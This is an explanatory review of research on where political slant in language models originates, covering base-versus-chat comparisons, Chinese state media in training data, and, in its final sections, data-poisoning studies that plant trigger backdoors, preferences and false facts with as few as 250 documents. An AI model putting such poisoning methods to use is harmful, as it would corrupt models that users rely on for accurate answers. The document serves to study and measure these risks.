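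The training data had almost no politics in it, so the link between "true" and "left-leaning" probably came from somewhere else. Pythia may have learned in pretraining that certain political claims tend to appear near scientific ones. The topics partly fit that explanation. The lean was to the left on climate, energy and labour unions, but to the right on taxation. The true statements may also have shared a style with the left-leaning ones. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a simple model that counts short word sequences, and it explained the lean for only one of the four datasets.

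Ceron and colleagues provide the more direct evidence. In the 2025 version of their study, most base models already took the same sides as their pretraining corpora on the eight policy issues, and this agreement persisted through post-training. Political documents were also less common in the post-training data than in the pretraining data.

Scarcity is a weak argument, though, because post-training examples directly teach the model how to answer users. Fulay and colleagues' findings on reward models suggest that even examples with no political content can change how a model treats politics. The match in base models is a better argument, although it comes from a comparison on only eight broad issues.

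### How far post-training can move a leaning

Deliberate post-training can shift a model's stated views. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) trained a left-wing and a right-wing version of each of two small chat models, Microsoft's Phi-3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They drew 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from English-language party manifestos. They paired each statement with two possible replies, agreement and disagreement, and trained the model to give a higher probability to the reply that suited the chosen side. Each version learned from 20,000 such examples, a tiny amount of text compared with a pretraining corpus.

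On voting-advice statements, most scores moved in the intended direction. The shifts to the right were larger, probably because the models started on the left and had more room to move that way. When the researchers asked for short opinionated summaries, the models' ranking stayed the same, but nearly all of them still leaned left, including most of those trained to lean right. Training on agreement and disagreement seems to have changed the models' questionnaire answers more than their writing.

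Although the training used only English, the models' answers in German, French, Spanish and Italian moved almost as far as their English answers. The researchers had already found few differences between these languages in the six chat models that answered consistently. A slant in German answers may therefore come from English text or English post-training, and German websites could be the wrong place to look for its source. The result may not extend to languages such as Chinese or Arabic, for which *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* reports clearer differences.

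### Why a base model can look neutral

Any comparison that starts from a neutral base model depends on whether the measurement could have detected a leaning. In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) put questions from a European survey of values to more than 30 base and chat models. They asked each question in eight languages, with all 120 possible orders of the five answers, two kinds of label and three ways of ending the prompt. That made 5,760 versions of each question, all with the same meaning.

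They then counted how often each model gave its own most common answer. A model choosing at random would do so 20% of the time. On the first ten questions, the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B reached 62.7% and the base version only 27.6%. All seven models above 40% were chat models. For the base version, the order of the options carried about 60 times as much information about the answer as the language of the question did, while for the chat version, the language mattered slightly more than the order.

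Other researchers found similar behaviour with yes-or-no political questions in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025). The base version of Olmo answered "no" to all 1,222 prompts. Llama's 70-billion-parameter base model gave "yes" an average probability of 55%, with a spread across questions of only 9 percentage points. Its chat version averaged 50%, with a spread of 41 points. The wider spread means the chat model took a strong position on most questions, which the base model hardly ever did.

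Unstable answers can hide a political leaning. Suppose a base model favours the left-wing answer by 0.3 in log-odds but also favours whichever option comes first by 2. The left-wing answer then scores 2.3 when it comes first and −1.7 when it comes second, so the model chooses it only in the first case. Counting choices over both orders would give an even split, and the model would look neutral. If post-training reduces the effect of order to 0.1, the scores become 0.4 and 0.2, and the model chooses the left-wing answer every time. The same count would then show a large shift to the left, although the leaning is still 0.3.

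Bladon and Bent's method avoids this problem, because averaging the log-odds over both orders gives 0.3 before and after. Qwen's base model also put 99.8% of its probability on the two letters, so it was clearly treating the prompt as a multiple-choice question, but how it split that probability between them might not have depended on the content of the dispute. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't tell whether post-training installs a preference or makes an existing one visible to the probe. Their accounts also leave out Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tiananmen, the subjects on which text written under Chinese censorship would differ most from other text.

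Post-training can make a weak leaning consistent, as in the example. It can also strengthen a leaning or replace it with another, as Weeber and colleagues partly did when they moved left-leaning models to the right. These three effects would look alike in a comparison that starts from an apparently neutral base model. Graf and colleagues observed that preferences planted in pretraining can fade after fine-tuning, so a model's final answers can also understate what it learned from the web.

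### Measuring slant without asking questions

Lerner and Yvon's perplexity test on party texts avoids the problem, because the model doesn't have to answer anything. They tested the base and chat versions of five models. The texts, in 37 languages, were manifestos, speeches in national parliaments and European Parliament debates. Because longer passages are easier to predict, they matched the manifestos and national speeches by length across parties.

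On Lerner and Yvon's scale from 0 to 4, where 2.0 is fair, nationalist and radical-right parties scored between 0.4 and 0.8 in all ten models. Social democrats scored between 3.0 and 3.3. The largest change between a base model and its chat version was 0.6, for conservative parties in Google's Gemma 3. In the European Parliament debates, the perplexities of the base and chat versions correlated at 0.97 or higher. Lerner and Yvon conclude that this kind of unfairness comes from pretraining and that post-training hardly affects it.

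The European Parliament figures confirm that perplexity does not measure opinion. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a perplexity of 17.7 for the Socialists, 17.8 for the centre-right European People's Party and 17.9 for a Eurosceptic group on the right. Its perplexity for the Greens was 21.0, close to the 21.7 for members outside any group, many of them from the far right. If the model simply favoured the left, the Greens would not be so much harder for it to predict than conservatives.

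Some of the differences could come from vocabulary, unusual names or a speaker's style, or from how often the texts of large parties appear online. Post-training would probably not change these effects much. A correlation of 0.99 between base and chat versions therefore shows that pretraining determines which parties' language is familiar to the model, but not that it determines the model's position on migration or taxes.

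A model's familiarity with a party's language can still affect users. Lerner and Yvon compared the base models' perplexities with an automatic measure of how well the chat models translated each party's speeches. Parties whose texts were harder to predict tended to get worse translations, with rank correlations from −0.43 to −0.88. With only eight parties, a correlation must be stronger than about −0.74 to be statistically significant, and only the two Qwen models had correlations that strong. If the effect is real, a chatbot could give balanced answers about politics and still translate some parties' speeches into French less well than others.

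The table compares base and chat versions on the measures that the different groups used.

| Measure | Model | Base | Chat | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for China, in log-odds | Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.15 | +2.91 | Bladon and Bent |
| How often the model gives its most common answer | Llama 3.1 70B | 27.6% | 62.7% | Labat and colleagues |
| Predictability of social democrats' texts (0 to 4) | Llama 3.1 70B | 3.3 | 3.1 | Lerner and Yvon |
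| Predictability of nationalists' texts (0 to 4) | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.4 | 0.6 | Lerner and Yvon |

The measures that require an answer changed greatly, while those that only require predicting text barely changed. Web text probably determines which political language a model knows well and which ideas it associates. Post-training has more influence on whether the model takes a side when asked, and how firmly. Neither group's evidence rules out that the other stage also affects which side the model takes.

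### An experiment that would separate the two

To measure each stage's contribution, researchers could pretrain two models on corpora that are identical except for their political mix, one further left and one further right, and then give both exactly the same post-training. Let S be a slant score on which higher means further left. The share of the difference between the corpora that survives post-training is

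share kept = (S_left,chat − S_right,chat) / (S_left,base − S_right,base)

If the base models score 0.2 and −0.2 and the chat models score 0.6 and 0.5, the gap has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.1, so a quarter of the corpus effect survives. Both chat models lean left, and since one of them came from a right-leaning corpus, post-training must have supplied much of that lean. A surviving share above 1 would mean that post-training amplifies the corpus effect, and a share near 0 would mean that it replaces it. The slant score would have to work on base models, for example by comparing the probabilities of matched left-wing and right-wing sentences. Otherwise, measuring the gap between the base models would have the same problems as a survey. Repeating the experiment with a second kind of post-training would show whether the share depends on the method developers use.

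*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports a similar exchange for cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists study in people. The researchers swapped instruction datasets between models with different pretraining. The models overwhelmingly kept their original biases, and when grouped by those biases, they clustered by pretraining rather than by instruction data. This supports the view that slant comes from pretraining, but a tendency to misjudge probabilities may be harder to train away than an opinion about taxes. Developers also have more reason to target political opinions. The swapped models differed in more than the politics of their pretraining text, too.

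A cheaper step would be to follow one open model through its saved intermediate versions, as Bladon and Bent suggest. With Olmo 3, researchers could measure the slant after pretraining, after midtraining and after each kind of post-training. If it jumped after training on example conversations, they could examine those conversations, and if it jumped after training on preference pairs, they could examine the people or models that judged them. But some of the judges and conversation writers are language models that also learned from the web, so a slant that enters during post-training could still have begun on web pages in another model's corpus.

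## Can a source be shown to cause a slant? Chinese state media as a test

Comparing a base model with its chat version may show when a slant appeared, but not whose writing produced it. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight and colleagues started with one source, news that the Chinese state writes or selects, and examined its influence in six studies. In two, they searched for this news in an open corpus and trained an open model on it. In the other four, they tested commercial chatbots.

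Chinese news suits this purpose because one form of state control over it can be traced. The Communist Party's Publicity Department writes articles, and newspapers print them on its instructions. Members of the team had already identified 530,694 of these scripted articles from 2012 to 2022. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine, and called the whole collection state-coordinated media.

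Nearly all the scripted articles predate ChatGPT's release in late November 2022, so their writers were almost certainly not writing for chatbots. Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, makes a similar point in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*, where she says the results are not evidence that governments control their media with chatbots in mind. Any effect on the models would therefore be accidental contamination rather than deliberate poisoning.

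### State phrases on ordinary web pages

The researchers first compared the state articles with the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX. Because a saved web page often contains menus, adverts and parts of other articles, they looked for shared text rather than whole copies. They split each text into overlapping five-word sequences and scored each pair of texts from 0 (no sequences in common) to 1 (the same sequences in the same proportions). Two pages that each have 500 distinct sequences and share 100 of them score 0.2, and the researchers counted any pair scoring 0.2 or higher as a match. Two assistants then read a sample of pairs. Among the pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 86% involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

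The 3.1 million matches, 1.64% of the Chinese documents, are a large number for a web corpus. When Waight and colleagues searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, they matched 0.13% of documents, so state-coordinated media was about 12 times as common. They also point out that the state media matches are 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own site, but that comparison is a little unfair because it counts state text on any website and Wikipedia text on only one.

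The share was much higher for political documents. Between 3.28% and 23.98% of documents that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions matched state media, depending on the keyword, while documents about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Unlike most sources, a state can raise its topic share by censoring other people's documents as well as by publishing its own. If the state supplies 100 pages on a subject and other people supply 300, its share is 25%. If censors then remove half of the other pages, its share rises to 40%.

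The method both inflates and deflates the 24% figure. A matching page may contain only a few sentences of state text. The keywords also probably favour official writing. A page counted as being about a party plenum, for example, only if it contained the full terms for "Communist Party", "Central Committee" and "plenary session", which a sarcastic forum post might not use. But the collection covers only two kinds of state intervention, and match rates were higher when the researchers also searched for articles from the state news agency Xinhua and transcripts of the main evening television news.

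Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from websites that the researchers could identify as Chinese government or news sites, compared with 7.6% of all the Chinese documents. The ten sites with the most matches supplied about 21,000 of them, less than 1% of the total, and included a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading novels. Some of these pages reprint news articles, but the researchers think the matches probably come more often from other people's writing that repeats standard official phrases. A developer who checked only web addresses would miss most of this text, because an address doesn't show who first wrote the words.

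### What commercial models can recite

The training data of OpenAI and Anthropic is not public, so the researchers looked for state text in it by testing what the companies' models had memorised. They selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other documents in CulturaX, and 1,000 phrases typical of the other documents. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real one. A phrase counted as memorised if less than 40% of the characters had to change to turn the model's ending into the real one.

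The five models, three from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. The ordinary phrases were a demanding comparison because many were notices that websites often repeat, such as the statement that an article represents only its author's views. With a stricter limit of 20% of characters, the rate for state phrases roughly halved.

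Political slogans might simply be easy to guess. To test this, the researchers looked up the first half of each phrase in a sample of 9.5 million Chinese web documents and recorded how it continued. They then calculated the entropy of the continuations:

H = −Σ *p* · log *p*

*p* is the share of cases in which a particular continuation follows. H is 0 if the text always continues the same way, and it grows as the continuations become more varied. The median H was 0.84 for state phrases and 0.002 for ordinary ones, so the state phrases were harder to guess. However, the researchers counted only exact matches, so two endings that differed by one word counted as different continuations, although the memorisation test would have accepted either. The state phrases may therefore be somewhat more predictable than these figures suggest.

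In a harder test, the researchers used three-sentence passages picked at random from 6,499 articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. The models reproduced a passage closely in 50 of roughly 32,000 attempts, 26 of them by Claude 3 Opus. Some of the reproduced passages were formulaic. Xi's message of condolence to Russia after a plane fire, for example, closely resembles his message to Lebanon after the Beirut explosion. Others contained details that a model could hardly have guessed word for word, such as the exact new rates in the announcement of a 2015 interest-rate cut.

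This is good evidence that the models' training data includes text that originated with the Chinese state. It doesn't show how the text got there, because a leader's speech appears in newspapers, on government websites and in books. It is also weak evidence about slant, since a model can recite a slogan without becoming more favourable to the party that coined it.

### Adding state news to an open model

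To test the effect on answers, the researchers continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese. The ideal test, training a large model with and without state media, was too expensive. The researchers trained separate copies of Llama on three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other news from state-controlled newspapers, and random Chinese web pages from CulturaX. They saved each copy ten times, once after every 6,400 training examples.

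The researchers then gave all the saved versions and the original model the same post-training, on about 6,700 mostly English instructions, so that they could answer questions. They gave each version 144 prompts about China, written in Chinese. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's and chose the one more favourable to China. If a copy's slant had not changed, its answer would be chosen about half the time. The copy trained on scripted news had its answer chosen almost 80% of the time after only 6,400 examples (at most 3.3 million tokens).

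That result alone would not show that state media caused the change. The original model knew little Chinese, so almost any Chinese text might have changed its answers. Chinese writing about China may also be more favourable than English writing, even without state involvement. The random web pages test both possibilities because they are in the same language and of similar length but contain no detectable state text.

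The unscripted news is a closer comparison. The researchers matched each scripted article with an unscripted one from the same year, of similar length and on a similar broad topic. If newspaper style and topics such as party meetings were enough to change the answers, both kinds of news would have the same effect. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. The difference between the two kinds of news measures the added effect of scripting. It probably understates the overall effect of media control, because the state also controls the newspapers that published the unscripted articles.

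The table shows how the models answered one question after 64,000 examples.

| Additional training text | What it shares with scripted news | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Yes, the central government concentrates power |
| Random Chinese web pages | Language and length | Yes, with a government led by the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state news | Language, length, year and broad topic | No, it is a hybrid system |
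| Scripted state news | – | No, it is a democracy |

Other answers show the effect less clearly. When the researchers asked whether Chinese local elections are fair, even the original model said they are, to a certain extent. The copy trained on random web pages said so without qualification and wrongly described China as having a multi-party system. The win rate also measures how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much, so a copy that added one positive adjective to every answer would score 100%. The researchers therefore also had GPT-4o judge each answer on its own, and scripted news again had the largest effect.

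Training on scripted news affected English answers less than Chinese ones. Among other languages, the effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and somewhat smaller in Korean. It was larger in languages that shared more of their tokens with simplified Chinese. Answers to prompts about countries other than China changed much less.

### How far the experiment applies to commercial models

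In this experiment, state news caused a slant, but the conditions differed from those in which a company trains a chatbot. Every document in the extra training was a state article, whereas a real corpus mixes state text with vast amounts of other text. The state articles also came last, and models tend to remember recent training text better than earlier text. Waight and colleagues acknowledge these differences and present the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism, not as an estimate of the effect's size in commercial models.

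The model's Chinese was weak and it had probably seen almost no Chinese state media before, so the researchers could be fairly sure that the text they added caused the effect. But the model also had little other Chinese text to counterbalance the additions, and a model that has read millions of independent Chinese pages might shift less. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, so the result is not peculiar to one model, though this does not show how a model with extensive Chinese training would respond.

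Another check suggests that post-training can weaken the effect. When the researchers translated the post-training instructions into Chinese, all three kinds of text moved the answers less, even though the instructions were general tasks not designed to correct political bias. Commercial chatbots go through much more post-training, probably including a lot in Chinese, so the effect on them could be smaller than in the experiment.

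### Asking the same chatbot in Chinese and English

The experiment yields a prediction that researchers can test on closed models. If Chinese text mainly affects Chinese answers, a chatbot that has learned from state media should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this first with GPT-3.5, following a plan they had registered in advance. They asked it, for example, whether Xi Jinping is a dictator and whether China's National People's Congress represents the people.

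Nine assistants fluent in Chinese compared the answers. The researchers translated one answer in each pair so that both appeared in the same language and the assistants couldn't tell which language each answer was originally in. For the 70 prompts about China, the assistants judged the originally Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time. For 191 prompts about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

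The researchers then used language models as judges to cover more prompts and chatbots. Answers in Chinese about China were more favourable in 72.6% of cases for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. The gap was wider in each company's larger model. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern. Three people labelled a sample of the pairs to check the judges, and correcting the results with their labels changed them little.

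Because actual users ask differently, the researchers repeated the test with 822 prompts people had given ChatGPT in Chinese and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer websites, all mentioning Xi or the Communist Party. The models were again more favourable in Chinese. In a sample of 98 ChatGPT conversations about Chinese politics, 46 began with a request to write something, often for school or work, and 29 with a question. Slanted text could therefore also reach people who never asked for the chatbot's opinion.

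The gap between languages has several possible explanations besides state media. For example, ordinary Chinese writers may describe their own country more favorably. The pretraining experiment is partial evidence against this, since random Chinese web text had less effect than scripted news. But Chinese websites are also censored, so text sampled from them may not reflect what people would write freely.

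A chatbot might also treat a prompt in Chinese as a sign that the user lives in China, and criticize China less as a result. The prompts about other countries can't rule this out, because the effect would mostly appear in answers about China. The preference for China that Bladon and Bent found in Qwen appeared only in the chat version, so Chinese-language post-training could also contribute to the slant. Waight and colleagues tested only finished models, which reflect both pretraining and post-training.

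A gap also doesn't show which language is slanted. If English-language text is unfairly hostile to China's government, the English answers would be too harsh, and the Chinese ones could look favourable by comparison. Either way, the political environment in which people write would be affecting the answers, but the gap alone doesn't justify calling one of them biased.

The effect is also modest compared with the slant of a Chinese developer's own model. When the researchers compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o in the same language, DeepSeek's answers were more favourable to China for 99% of the prompts, in both English and Chinese. If state media reaches American chatbots through the web, it has not made them as favourable to China as a model whose developer is subject to Chinese regulation.

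### Press freedom in 37 countries

If media control causes the language gap, other countries with controlled media should show it too. Waight and colleagues studied 37 countries, from Sweden and Estonia to Vietnam and Turkmenistan. Each has at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language, so its media would dominate the text in that language, and GPT-4o could translate each language reliably. They gave four models about 134 prompts per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a ranking by Reporters Without Borders.

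The less free a country's press, the more often answers in its own language favoured its government, institutions or leaders. For countries with the freest media, answers in the national language were about as favourable as the English ones, or somewhat less so. This is evidence against national pride as a simple explanation, since people presumably write proudly about their own country in Danish as well as in Turkmen.

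The result is still a correlation. Countries with little press freedom also tend to be poorer and to have less text online, and a chatbot that writes a language badly may give vaguer and therefore politer answers. To test for general politeness, the researchers asked about the United States and China in each language. The pattern mostly disappeared, although answers in the languages of less free countries were somewhat more favourable to China. The main result also held when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese. Other measures of censorship and media freedom gave similar results.

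These checks make it unlikely that the pattern comes from the English answers or from general politeness in some languages. But they can't separate the effect of state media from other things that make a country's politics look better in its own language. For instance, critics of Tajikistan's government may publish in Russian or English because they live abroad. Questions about individual leaders also showed much smaller differences than questions about countries and institutions, especially for the Claude models, which tend to avoid judging politicians. The study included 4,941 prompts, but its press freedom comparison uses only 37 countries.

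Waight and colleagues argue, reasonably, that state media control explains all six studies together better than any rival explanation does. General fondness for China might explain the gap between Chinese and English answers, but it wouldn't explain why scripted news shifts a model more than other news on similar subjects. The researchers have shown that state media text is present in training data, that it can cause a slant, and that commercial models slant in the expected direction. The weakest part of their case is that they have not measured how much of that slant comes from the text.

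### The same tests on newer models

The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024, so the team repeated several of them on models that were current when the paper appeared. Messing (2026), one of the paper's authors, reports that every newer model gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, press freedom and favourability towards the government correlated at −0.89. Good Authority shows the country-by-country results for GPT-5.5, which follow the same pattern. The original results are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to older models, but the alternative explanations remain, since poverty or a shortage of independent writing online would affect new models as well.

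Memorisation rates were much higher in the ten newer models than in the older ones. Some of that increase may come from a change in method. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, the newer models could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones. The researchers also had to change the prompts because some models, notably Gemini, responded with comments in English instead of continuing the phrase. They did not retest the older models under these conditions. Still, larger models generally memorise more of their training text, so a real increase is plausible.

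Messing also ranked nine of the newer models by how favourable they were to China within each language. A judge model compared their answers in pairs, and a statistical method called a Bradley–Terry model turned the results into scores. It assumes that if two models have strengths *s*₁ and *s*₂, the first wins with probability

P = *s*₁ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂)

A model with three times the strength of another would therefore win three out of four comparisons between them. DeepSeek V4 Pro came first in both Chinese and English, and its English answers used official expressions such as "whole-process people's democracy". A model that favours China equally in both languages shows no gap, however slanted it is, so the two-language test works only where at least one language is less affected.

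### What makes a source influential

Waight and colleagues hypothesize that an institution will influence models most under three conditions. It must produce a critical mass of text of a particular kind. It must phrase its main ideas consistently, which makes them easier for a model to learn. And its language must be scarce in the training data and used mostly in one country, so that few outsiders write about the same subjects in it. China's state media meets all three conditions to some degree, so the Chinese case can't show which matters most. The 37-country study can't show whether an exclusive language matters either, because it included only countries that have one.

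They examined language separately in a smaller study of childhood vaccination. Governments recommend different ages for the same vaccine, and official schedules are repetitive and widely copied. The researchers asked three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, when a child should receive each dose. Where a country's advice differs from that of the United States, GPT-4o gave the country's own age about 8% of the time if 60% of the language's speakers live there, and 16.8% of the time if 98% do. The model therefore seems more likely to give local advice when a language is spoken mostly in one country, but not by much. Even in these cases, the three models gave the American age between 51% and 69% of the time.

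The researchers think that companies, interest groups and religious denominations could influence models in the same way. Their evidence does not yet show this, because vaccination schedules also come from governments. Unlike a state, smaller groups can't censor their opponents or order newspapers to print their articles. They may also be unable to afford to publish everything for free, whereas Chinese state outlets often have no paywall.

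A small group could still meet the first two conditions on a narrow subject. Opponents of a local bypass might write most of what exists about it, and a political movement may repeat its slogans as consistently as a party newspaper does. Deduplication did not remove the state phrases from CulturaX, because most of the matching documents also contained other text. Slogans that a group's supporters quote in their own posts would survive deduplication for the same reason.

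The language condition is the hardest for most groups to meet. A campaign in English competes with the largest body of text on the web, so it would supply only a small share of the text on most political topics. A dominant broadcaster or church in a country such as Iceland or Malta, where few people elsewhere write in the national language, could meet the condition much more easily.

This difference may come partly from what researchers can detect. Waight and colleagues found signs of influence in commercial models by comparing the models' answers in a language with a lot of state text to their answers in a language with less. If an English-language forum had shifted a chatbot's views, the shift could carry over into other languages, as happened when Weeber and colleagues trained models on English party manifestos. Researchers might then have no unaffected language for comparison. To find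 such an influence, they would have to vary how much of the forum's text a model learns from.

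## How much planted text does it take to change a model?

To measure how a model's answers depend on the amount of text from one source, researchers have to train a separate copy for each amount. Security researchers have done this with poisoning, where they choose the planted text and know which behaviour to look for. Their best-known result is that 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, but planting political opinions probably works differently.

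*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) found that an outsider could have taken control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images, for $60. Earlier experiments suggested that this share could be enough to mislead a model. The researchers knew of no one who had done this, and the maintainers of six of the ten collections they examined adopted a safeguard they recommended.

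In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) then pretrained language models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1%, or 100 million tokens, was planted. They tried to make the models write gibberish, repeat private instructions, comply with harmful requests, or prefer one thing to another. All of these effects except compliance with harmful requests measurably outlasted post-training. The gibberish backdoor also survived at a poison rate of 0.001%, or 1 million tokens. But every model trained on the same amount of text, so the results could not show whether a larger corpus needs proportionally more planted text.

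### The same 250 documents at every size

Larger models usually train on more text. If an attacker needed to plant 0.1% of every corpus, poisoning a model trained on Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would take 5.9 billion planted tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the amount needed grows in proportion to the corpus.

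The researchers pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for choosing corpus size. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random positions. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

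They planted the same kind of gibberish backdoor as Zhang and colleagues. They compared the perplexity of the model's writing with and without the trigger phrase in the prompt, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a visible breakdown. With 250 planted documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but 100 documents were too few to create the backdoor.

The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. In the largest corpus, that is

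420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%,

which is one token in about 620,000. The table gives the same calculation for each model at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Tokens in the corpus | Poison rate with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

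In both the smallest and the largest model, 250 planted documents were enough to create the backdoor. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's corpus, and the same share of the largest model's corpus would have been about 5,400 documents. The backdoor also developed at a similar pace in small and large models. Halfway through training, for example, a small and a large model had processed the same number of planted documents but very different amounts of other text, and the backdoor was about equally strong.

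Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed pretraining a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor's success depended mainly on how many planted documents the model had processed. The number of planted examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, a form of post-training on example conversations, even when the researchers increased the ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

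### Why the number of documents mattered

Whether a backdoor works probably depends on the planted documents' share of the passages that contain its trigger, as with topic share, and not on the size of the corpus. Almost nobody else writes the trigger phrase, so that share is close to 100% whether the corpus holds 6 billion tokens or 260 billion.

The model needed somewhere between 100 and 250 examples to pick up the gibberish backdoor. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution by the extra text. Some dilution does occur. When they continued training the language-switching models on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor slowly weakened.

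### A political opinion has competition

Souly and colleagues argue that researchers should analyse poisoning by the number of planted documents, not by their percentage, but they tested only backdoors. Their results don't show that 250 posts could change what a chatbot says about migration, because other people write about migration constantly.

Planted documents would compete with a large amount of political text already in Olmo 3's pretraining corpus. Ceron and colleagues labelled about 6% of the corpus as left-leaning or right-leaning, which would be about 580 million of its 9.7 billion web pages. Even if nine in ten of those labels were wrong, 58 million political documents would remain, and 250 new ones would add one for every 230,000 already there. If the developers doubled the corpus by adding more of the same mixture, competing documents would double too, so a group would have to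 double its output to keep its share of the topic.

Narrow subjects lie between these extremes. If other people had written 2,000 documents about the town bypass, 250 planted ones would make up 11% of the total. A political claim about a subject nobody else had written about would face as little competition as a trigger phrase, so the result about backdoors comes closest to applying to opinions in these data voids.

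Evidence on ordinary facts also suggests that frequency matters. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that how often a fact appears in the pretraining data strongly predicts whether a model will recall it. But frequency does not explain everything. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes that models tend to prefer the correct answer to a question, even though corpora often contain contradictory ones. This tendency would help a model resist a false claim about a river's length, but it would help less against planted text that takes a side on how high taxes should be, because neither side is simply correct.

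Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training, or whether more complex behaviours need more documents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder behaviour. After full post-training, 20% of prompts produced it at least once in 32 tries when the poison rate was 0.1%, but only about 1% did with 2,500 documents, in a single run. So 250 documents isn't a universal threshold, even for backdoors.

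The share of planted text can matter more than the number of documents. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a liking for Catholicism during fine-tuning and found that its strength depended on the share of planted examples, not their number. Graf and colleagues estimate that planted text has a 0.13% chance of reaching a corpus, and they apply the figure of 250 only to backdoors.

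### Planting preferences and false facts

One of Zhang and colleagues' four experiments came closer to a political slant because it had no trigger. They planted text that favoured one side in 50 comparisons of products, such as two brands of printer, and 50 comparisons of facts, such as the lengths of two rivers. In the factual comparisons, the planted answer was always wrong. They then used new questions to check whether the model gave a higher probability to a sentence stating the planted answer or to one stating the opposite.

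After post-training, the poisoned models chose the planted answer more often than unpoisoned models did, on questions about both products and facts. One poisoned model output that Texas is slightly smaller than California, with false areas for both states. Anyone who asks about a planted topic could get a planted answer like this one.

However, the researchers tested this only at a poison rate of 0.1%. The finding that the effect of planted text survives at 0.001% applies only to the gibberish backdoor. If the 100 comparisons shared the 100 million planted tokens equally, each received about a million, or roughly eight novels' worth of text. The rest of the training data probably contained much less about which of two printers is more reliable, so most of what the model read on each comparison was probably planted. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about subjects on which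 many people disagree in print.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, varied the share of false text. They continued the pretraining of Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 well-established facts. Some texts gave the right answer, and others gave a plausible wrong one, such as that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. The false answers came in several styles, including news reports, forum posts and encyclopedia entries.

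When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer to 5–9% of questions. That rate rose to 27–33% when half the texts were false and to over 55% when at least 90% were, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. Unclear answers mostly stayed between 25% and 35%, so the false answers mainly replaced correct ones. Overall, the rate of false answers was roughly 0.6 times the share of false text, as one would expect if the planted text were competing with other text.

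During training, by contrast, the number of flipped beliefs often stayed level for a long stretch and then changed quickly. Churina and colleagues measured a model's preference between the two answers in log-odds, with positive numbers favouring the true one, and counted a belief as flipped when the log-odds fell below zero. When the model was trained only on false texts, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 training steps. The researchers put this at roughly 100,000 tokens, although their batch settings would allow up to a million.

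Some of the abruptness may come from counting flips. If the preference falls from 0.1 to −0.1, the odds change only from 1.1 to 1 in favour of the true answer to 1.1 to 1 against it, but this counts as a complete reversal. Several beliefs near zero could flip at almost the same time even if the preferences were changing smoothly. The practical risk remains, because a user who receives only the more probable answer would also see a sudden change.

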